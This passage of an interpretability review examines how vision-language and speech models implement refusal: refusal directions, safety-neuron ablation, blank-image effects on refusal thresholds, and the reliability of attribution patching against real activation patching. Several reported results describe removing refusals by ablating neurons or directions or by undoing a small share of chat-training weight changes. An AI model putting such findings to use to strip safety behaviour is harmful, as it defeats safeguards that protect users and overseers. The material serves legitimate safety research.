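The neuron counts are better evidence that visual refusal is spread out, and they are compatible with a strong first direction. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 along one direction. Ablating one neuron removes 0.01, which is too small for any test to detect, while ablating the direction removes the total of 10. Visual refusal could therefore be spread across many neurons but lie along fairly few directions.

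### Losing the decision or losing the phrase

The causal test gives higher scores to neurons that make phrases such as "I cannot" more likely. Ablating these neurons might therefore remove the usual wording of a refusal without removing the decision to refuse.

To check this, Li and colleagues divided the drop in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, by the drop in stock refusal phrases. A ratio near 1 means that real refusals fell about as much as the phrases did, and a ratio near 0 means that the model mostly kept refusing in other words. On one set of typed requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 for Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 for GLM-4.1V. It also depended on the requests. Gemma's ratio was 0.97 on that set but 0.09 on another, where its stock phrases fell by 23.5 points and its judged refusals by only 2.

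*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of text models, offers a reason to expect this. It describes a pathway in which attention layers carry the information that a request is harmful and feed-forward layers (MLPs) write the refusal. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, harmfulness remained detectable during the reasoning, but the strong writing of refusal came mainly at the start of the answer. In the models that Li and colleagues illustrate, most of the text neurons are in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. The search may have found a compact set of neurons that write refusals, while harm recognition is spread over parts it didn't flag.

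### Words inside a picture

Li and colleagues tested ten vision-language models on harmful pictures and on harmful requests rendered as images of text, using the same neutral typed prompt for both. All ten models refused the rendered text more often. Refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent for the pictures and from 62 to 100 percent for the rendered text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8 percent of the pictures and 89.2 percent of the rendered requests, while GLM-4.1V refused 10.4 and 61.7 percent.

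Li and colleagues infer that the models read the words, which then trigger the refusal mechanism learned from text. That is plausible, but part of the gap may arise because rendered text states the intent more clearly than a picture does. An image of the sentence shows whose door it is, which a photograph of someone picking a lock doesn't. When the typed request was an unrelated harmless question, the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B even refused harmful pictures more often than rendered text (17.5 percent against about 11 percent).

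### What a blank image does

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 22 settings, each consisting of one model with its reasoning mode on or off. The image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of them, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0 percent of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1 percent with it.

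Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues used 472 requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text, which leaves little room for an image to raise the refusal rate. Many of the harmless requests lie closer to the boundary, where a small shift can change the answer. The two studies also test somewhat different things. An ordinary photograph moved the threshold about as far as a blank image did (a correlation of 0.97 across settings), so the presence of an image can matter much more than its content.

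Zhang and colleagues then looked for where the image affects refusal. In most settings, the image came after the request. These models process a prompt from left to right, so an image there can't change the activations at the words of the request, yet refusal still shifted. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image raised refusals from 46 to 82 of 100 harmless requests. Preventing later positions from attending to the image lowered this to 55. In a separate run, the researchers took the image's average effect on activations at the last input position, halfway through the network, and added it to requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, compared with 39 after a random change of the same size.

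In that model, then, something unrelated to harm can change refusal by acting after the model has read the request. But a refusal signal at the last input position moved in the same direction as refusal in only three of the five models examined, and hardly moved in the other two.

### Carrying refusal from text to images

If text and images share a late stage of processing, a refusal direction fitted on text should work on images. D'Incà and colleagues built a safety method on this idea. After correcting for the general effect of image input, they push an activation further towards refusal only if it already points that way. With no harmful images in the fitting data, Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe images rose from 14.2 to 78.5 percent, and its refusals of safe ones from 0.1 to 2.2 percent. Gains across five models ranged from 25 to 68 points. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on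 a general test of image understanding from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. The same direction raised refusals on video too, from 28.8 to 88.2 percent in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent in InternVL3.5.

Because the method amplifies an existing tendency, the backbone must already have had some information about unsafe images along the text direction, though too weak to cause many refusals in ordinary use. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) caution in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* that a model steered along a direction may normally refuse through a different mechanism.

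*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap that such methods are meant to close. In a pilot test, a model responded safely 98.3 percent of the time when the harmful cue was in the text, and 53.3 percent when it was only in the image. Among the failures the paper examined, 37 percent of replies ignored the risky part of the image. The other 63 percent took it into account without recognising the danger, as when a model identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts.

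They also report that harmful words received 16.23 percent of the attention paid to text, while the harmful parts of images received 2.98 percent of the attention paid to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image can take up hundreds of tokens with only a few showing the dangerous object. The object could therefore get a small share even if the model attended to every token equally.

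Xiao and colleagues' transfer result is more persuasive. They took the difference between activations for harmful text, which the model refused, and for risky images, which it didn't. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding this difference at layer 16 raised refusal much more for risky images than for harmless ones. Layer 16 comes just before layers 19 to 30, where adding a refusal direction raises refusal of almost anything. When they trained only the layer-16 direction further, unsafe replies fell from 46.7 to 19.8 percent on a benchmark that wasn't used for training. Replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2 to 69.9 percent, so the model wasn't simply refusing everything.

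The overlap between text and images is only partial, however. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared a text refusal direction with the average shift that an image causes. The cosine similarity was positive in all 15 combinations of five models and three layers, but its mean was 0.35, which corresponds to about 12 percent of a direction's squared length. Transferring the image-shift direction between two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, had almost no effect. This is little evidence about whether the two models refuse in similar ways, since separately trained networks would not be expected to use the same coordinates.

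Models also differ in how cleanly refusal separates from answering. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to abstain if they were unsure about a harmless image. Abstaining and answering were clearly separated along a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL, moderately in LLaVA-v1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. Suppressing the refusal-related activations still restored answers in all three. The models were refusing out of caution, which may work differently from refusing harmful requests.

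### From pictures to sound

A spoken request is most like rendered text, because in both cases the backbone must extract words from non-text input. Speech may be even closer to typed text, since many audio encoders began as speech recognisers. Foo and Lee fitted a direction on text that also worked on speech, which is consistent with this similarity. If the similarity extends to neurons, refusal of spoken requests should depend on the same few dozen neurons as refusal of typed ones. One could test this by using typed requests to find those neurons in a speech model, then ablating them while the model processes spoken requests.

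Tone, music and background sound are more like photographs, because a transcript leaves them out. As with images, words had an influence that the raw input lacked. Yang and colleagues' models refused less when the prompt also described the background sound. The effect of emotion on refusal, like that of a blank image, differed between the models that Feng and colleagues tested.

The analogy with speech has limits because in these experiments a picture accompanies a typed request, whereas a spoken request usually stands alone. The picture and the typed request also occupy separate tokens, but the word "lock" and the tone in which someone says it share the same audio tokens. A researcher therefore can't block attention to the tone without also blocking the word.

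For a gradient map, the main lesson is that concentration in the input and concentration inside the network are separate properties. Let $x_j$ stand for the signal in audio token $j$, and consider three invented models:

| Model | Inside | Refusal margin | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One unit reads token 4 with weight 5 | $5x_4$ | 100% on token 4 |
| B | Fifty units read token 4 with weight 0.1 each | $5x_4$ | 100% on token 4 |
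| C | One unit adds up all ten tokens | $x_1 + \dots + x_{10}$ | 10% on each token |

A and B have identical maps, but ablating one unit removes the whole margin in A and only a fiftieth of it in B. C's mechanism is as compact as A's, but its map is completely flat.

If a threatening tone on one word caused a refusal through weak contributions from thousands of neurons, the gradient map could still peak sharply at that word, but a search for the responsible neurons would find almost nothing. The wording of the lock question might instead act through a small set of text neurons, while the gradient is spread over "pick the lock" and "neighbour's" because the harm comes from combining them.

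An effect like that of the blank image might not appear in a gradient map. If the mere presence of audio adds a constant $b$ to the refusal margin, the margin becomes $G(x) + b$, which has the same slopes as $G(x)$. A researcher could measure $b$ by comparing the margins for a typed request with and without a silent recording attached.

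## Whether gradients predict the effects of interventions

Researchers can test whether large gradients mark the places that matter by intervening on those places and comparing the results with the gradients. They have done this many times in text models, where gradients often serve as a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute. Agreement between the gradients and the measured effects ranges from almost perfect to none.

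### Estimating a patch from a slope

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every place it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ its activation in the run that supplies the patch, and $M$ the output score, such as the refusal margin. The estimated effect is

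$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a),$$

the difference in activation times the slope of the score. The real effect is what activation patching would measure.

Suppose an attention head in the backbone divides its attention between "neighbour's" and the rest of the lock question, and the refusal margin rises by 10 times the share that goes to "neighbour's". With two options, the softmax makes this share $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the two scores. If $s$ is 0, the share is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. The gradient estimate for the effect of a patch that raises $s$ to 0.4 is $10 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 1.0$. The patch raises the share to 0.599, so the true effect is 0.99.

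When $s$ is 8, the head gives "neighbour's" 99.97 percent of its attention, and the slope of the share is 0.000335. A patch from a recording about "my own" door lowers $s$ to 0. The estimated change in the margin is −0.03, but the share falls to one half and the margin drops by 5.0. Patching in the other direction, from 0 to 8, gives an estimate of +20 for a true effect of +5.0. The estimated effect for the same pair of activations can therefore be far too small or far too large, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

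*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken halfway between the two activations usually give closer estimates than gradients at the starting point. In this example, the halfway estimate is 1.4, which is closer than the other two but still far too small.

### Early checks against real patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimated and real effects of connections between components. The match was fairly weak ($R^2$ = 0.27). They interpreted the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as important as they are.

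A weak correlation could produce that slope by itself. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation (here $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$) times the ratio of the two sets' spreads, so the estimated and real effects must have had almost equal spreads. That looks more like noise than a general doubling, although the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were clear overestimates. They also found that the estimates still beat an automated search based on real patching at finding the parts of a model responsible for a task.

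Kramár and colleagues studied the opposite error, components that matter but get low scores. One of the two common causes they found is the saturated softmax. They correct for it by recomputing the attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. In the example above, this gives the correct value of $10 \times (0.5 - 0.9997)$, or −5.0.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is +0.2. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent would give an estimated total of +0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. This takes an extra backward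 pass for every layer, or 28 for the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni. Self-repair creates the same pattern of opposing effects, so cancellation could well hide components that contribute to refusal.

Even with both remedies, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. They then actually patch the highest-scoring components, and patch random groups of the rest to estimate how large an effect they could have missed.

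### Better estimates, and where they still fail

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient. Its method, relevance patching, treats some quantities as constants on the backward pass, including the factor by which normalization divides a vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as using a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

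They tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out which of two people received something. Each pair of numbers below gives the correlation with real patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the real effects.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
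|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The improvement for feed-forward layers in GPT-2 is very large. The bottom row matters more for speech models, because Qwen2 7B is closely related to the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. Neither method does well on it. Attribution patching does worst there in the residual stream, where Foo and Lee removed their refusal directions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work that explains this by the large size of residual stream activations and by normalization, which makes the model respond to them nonlinearly.

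Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a share of the full range of effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it ran from 7 to 69 percent. They trace most of it to the curvature of everything downstream of the patched component, and they correct for it by adding a second-order term:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

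where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Dividing the size of the added term by the size of the first estimate also gives a warning score. In the saturated example, the added term is −0.107 and the first estimate is −0.027, so the score is 4, far above the cut-off of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang mark for one small model. The warning is correct, but the corrected estimate is still only −0.13, against a true effect of −5.0.

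Something similar happens in real models. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B from 20 to 4 percent on the task about two people, but only from 53 to 49 percent on recalling facts. Neither task is much like refusing a request, so it's hard to guess which result would be closer to the one for refusal.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components instead of calculating one from gradients at a single point. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, lets roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components run as normal, and mixes activations from a different input into the rest. Gradient descent then adjusts the ranking so that the unmodified components preserve the original output. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored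 1.95.

Arora and colleagues found that their rankings differ from those of the weaker gradient methods for feed-forward blocks but not for attention heads, which matches the GPT-2 small row of the table. This complicates research on refusal, because most of the text safety neurons that Li and colleagues illustrated in vision-language models were in feed-forward layers.

They also used the method to find the weight changes from chat training that refusal depends on. In Llama 3.1 8B, undoing the changes to 1 percent of the weights removed most refusals and lowered a score for following instructions only from 74.7 to 71.7. A ranking based on averaged gradients also found weights that refusal depends on, but undoing the changes to those lowered the score to 47.5. The ranking had selected weights that also matter for much else, much as the gradient rankings of Hu and colleagues selected words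 that also mattered in harmless prompts.

### Outside text models

Good agreement between estimated and real patching effects in one model is little evidence of good agreement in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other. In the second model, when the researchers swapped words such as "left" and "right", attribution patching gave slightly positive effects at several layers where real patching gave clearly negative ones.

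In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to study how Qwen2-Audio answers when a written claim contradicts the speaker's voice. By this estimate, text contributed 3.29 to the answer and audio contributed 0.18. As a check, they kept only the top 20 percent of components and found that these reproduced the full model's behaviour. This shows that the set was large enough, but a fifth of a model is a lot to keep, and the check doesn't test the ranking of components within the set or the 18 to 1 ratio of text to audio.

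Researchers have used these estimates to study refusal in text models. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) averages gradients along a path between two inputs to study how adding a refusal direction works. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) finds the five layers with the largest causal effects, then applies attribution patching within them. It warns that a component's estimated and actual effects can have opposite signs.

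### Why a perfect estimate inside the network would not be enough

Even an estimate that matched activation patching exactly for every component of a speech model wouldn't validate a gradient map of the recording. The estimate scores components at positions inside the network, whereas the map scores stretches of sound, and the encoder's attention mixes those stretches before they reach the backbone.

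Let $x_4$ and $x_7$ be the signals in two stretches of sound, and suppose the encoder's output at position 4 is $h_4 = 0.2x_4 + 0.8x_7$. If the refusal margin is $5h_4$, the backbone uses only position 4, so a perfect internal estimate attributes the margin entirely to position 4. The margin's slopes with respect to the sound are 1 for $x_4$ and 4 for $x_7$, so the gradient map, which squares them, assigns 94 percent to stretch 7 and 6 percent to stretch 4. Both results are correct, but a researcher who compared them position by position would conclude that one must be wrong.

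Information continues to mix across positions in the backbone. When Banerjee and colleagues stopped the answer position in Qwen2-Audio from attending to a false claim about the speaker's identity, the rate at which the model followed the voice rose only from 7 to 8 percent. When they stopped every position after the claim from attending to it, the rate rose to 72 percent, though this also somewhat reduced the model's basic ability. The claim had evidently been reaching the answer position through other tokens. Audio tokens also come before the end of the prompt, so information about "neighbour's" could reach the last position through the tokens for "door".

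A gradient map also provides only the slopes in the attribution patching formula. It has no activation difference because it doesn't specify what would replace the sound. If silence replaces a segment, each reading $x_i$ in it changes by $-x_i$, and the estimated effect is $-\sum_i g_i x_i$. Apart from the sign, this is the sum that measures only the effect of volume, so it can be near zero for a word even if silencing that word would remove the refusal. Whole words therefore seem to require real interventions.

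### One recording or many

A gradient map describes one recording, while the refusal direction that Foo and Lee removed is an average over hundreds. That average doesn't show which words mattered in any one request, or whether refusal depends equally on the direction for every request.

Gradient maps are difficult to average across recordings. The fifth audio token may fall on "lock" in one recording and on a pause in another, so an average by position means little. Averaging by type of segment, such as the object of the request, makes more sense. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged. Slopes of +2 and −2 in two recordings average to zero, although both recordings are sensitive. Kramár and colleagues therefore average absolute values. Gradient maps are unsigned, so their values can't cancel, but averaging each segment's share of the total gradient still hides the difference between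 a recording with a large total gradient and one with almost none.

More data also doesn't remove every error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same component in the same way from prompt to prompt, so the errors can remain after averaging. They measured some effects exactly, learned the typical error for each component, and used this to cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on a fact-completion task. If gradient maps of speech had equally regular errors, such as too much weight on quiet sounds, a few real interventions could correct many maps.

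The fair comparison is therefore between a map of one recording and interventions on the same recording, repeated for many recordings.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared gradients with the effects of interventions for refusal in a speech model. Foo and Lee ran the closest interventions, but they made no gradient maps, and their only test that removed all sound information did so by zeroing the encoder's entire output.

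The experiment would take few resources. It needs unmodified recordings of requests that the model clearly refuses, preferably with a refusal margin above 3, where the margin's sign is most reliable. It also needs a model that refuses often enough to provide these examples. Foo and Lee had to drop a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing.

A researcher would divide each recording into segments and rank them by total gradient energy. The researcher would then silence one segment at a time, keeping its length so that the other audio tokens stay in place, and rank the segments again by how far the margin falls. Here are invented results for the lock question.

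| Segment | Share of gradient map (%) | Gradient rank | Margin change when silenced | Silencing rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on my | 40 | 1 | −0.8 | 3 |
| neighbour's | 25 | 2 | −3.0 | 1 |
| pick the lock | 20 | 3 | −2.0 | 2 |
| How do I | 10 | 4 | −0.1 | 5 |
| door | 5 | 5 | −0.3 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If $d$ is the difference between a segment's two ranks and $n$ is the number of segments, then

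$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4+1+1+1+1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.6.$$

Five segments can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 21 of those would give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so a random ranking would do at least this well 17.5 percent of the time. With 100 separate recordings, the average correlation for random rankings would rarely be more than 0.1 from zero, so an average of 0.6 would be overwhelming evidence of some relationship.

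The correlation between gradients and the effects of silencing may only reflect how long or quiet the segments are. Long segments tend to collect more gradient energy and also to remove more when silenced, so the gradient ranking has to predict the effects better than a ranking by length does, unless the segments are all equally long. It also has to predict them better than a ranking by quietness. In the example, "on my" may come first only because the speaker says it softly. If correcting the map for loudness moves it down to third place and keeps the other segments in the same order, the correlation rises to 0.9, and the original map partly reflected loudness. Within a recording, the researcher can also check whether silencing a high-gradient segment lowers the margin more than silencing an equally quiet segment with a low gradient.

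As a further control, the researcher makes a second map for an unrelated question, "Is the speaker a man or a woman?", and uses it to predict the changes in the *refusal* margin. If it predicts them as well as the refusal map does, the peaks mark sounds that affect every output, which is the general reading of a peak.

Silencing a segment leaves a gap in the sentence, and the model may apologize for not hearing the request, which would hide a real drop in the margin. Repeating the test with a neutral word in place of the silence would show how much this matters. Silencing one segment at a time also misses cases where either of two words is enough to cause a refusal, so the researcher should silence pairs as well. Five segments have ten pairs, so each recording needs 16 forward passes in total, including one with nothing silenced.

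### Following the top segments through the layers

Silencing segments shows which sounds matter but not where the model uses them. To find where, the researcher could patch in activations from a harmless twin of each request, such as the one about "my own" door, one layer at a time. They would patch the audio tokens of the top-ranked segment, then those of a low-ranked segment of the same length, then the last position of the prompt. The twin has to differ from the request in the top-ranked segment, or the patch would copy in nothing new. The low-ranked segment needs a second twin whose wording differs in that segment.

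A researcher should measure how much of a patch inside the encoder is left at the projector before concluding that the patch had no effect. When Foo and Lee removed a direction inside the encoder, the margin didn't change, but only 2 to 3 percent of the removed component would have survived the encoder's final normalization and pooling. They therefore call the result uninformative.

The same runs could test attribution patching with almost no extra compute, since one backward pass gives the estimates for every layer. This would provide the first correlations between estimated and measured effects, by component type, for refusal in a speech model.

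### Results for and against gradients

Gradient maps would be a useful guide to important sounds if, across many recordings, their ranking of segments predicted the effects of silencing better than length, quietness and the map for the unrelated question did. The evidence would be stronger if, in the early layers, patching the top segment's audio tokens changed the margin more than patching a low-ranked segment's, and if the effect then moved to the last position at about the depth where Foo and Lee found the margin most sensitive. Even then, the gradient would identify only the important sound, and patching would still be needed to identify the layers.

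Some outcomes would weaken the case without refuting it. The map might work only after a correction for loudness, or only for requests with one blatant word. It might also work in Qwen2.5-Omni and fail in Ultravox, just as attribution patching worked in only one of Wulff and Cangelosi's two robot models. Researchers would then have to validate the maps for each model before relying on them.

An average correlation near zero would show that gradient maps should not be used to find important sounds, provided that silencing pairs of segments and substituting a neutral word gave the same result. A refusal map that predicted no better than the map for the speaker's sex would show this too. If the rankings agreed but patching the top segment's tokens had no effect at any layer of the backbone, the encoder would most likely have already moved the information to other tokens. The map would still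 be a fair guide to which sounds in the recording matter, but its peaks would be the wrong places to look for refusal inside the model.
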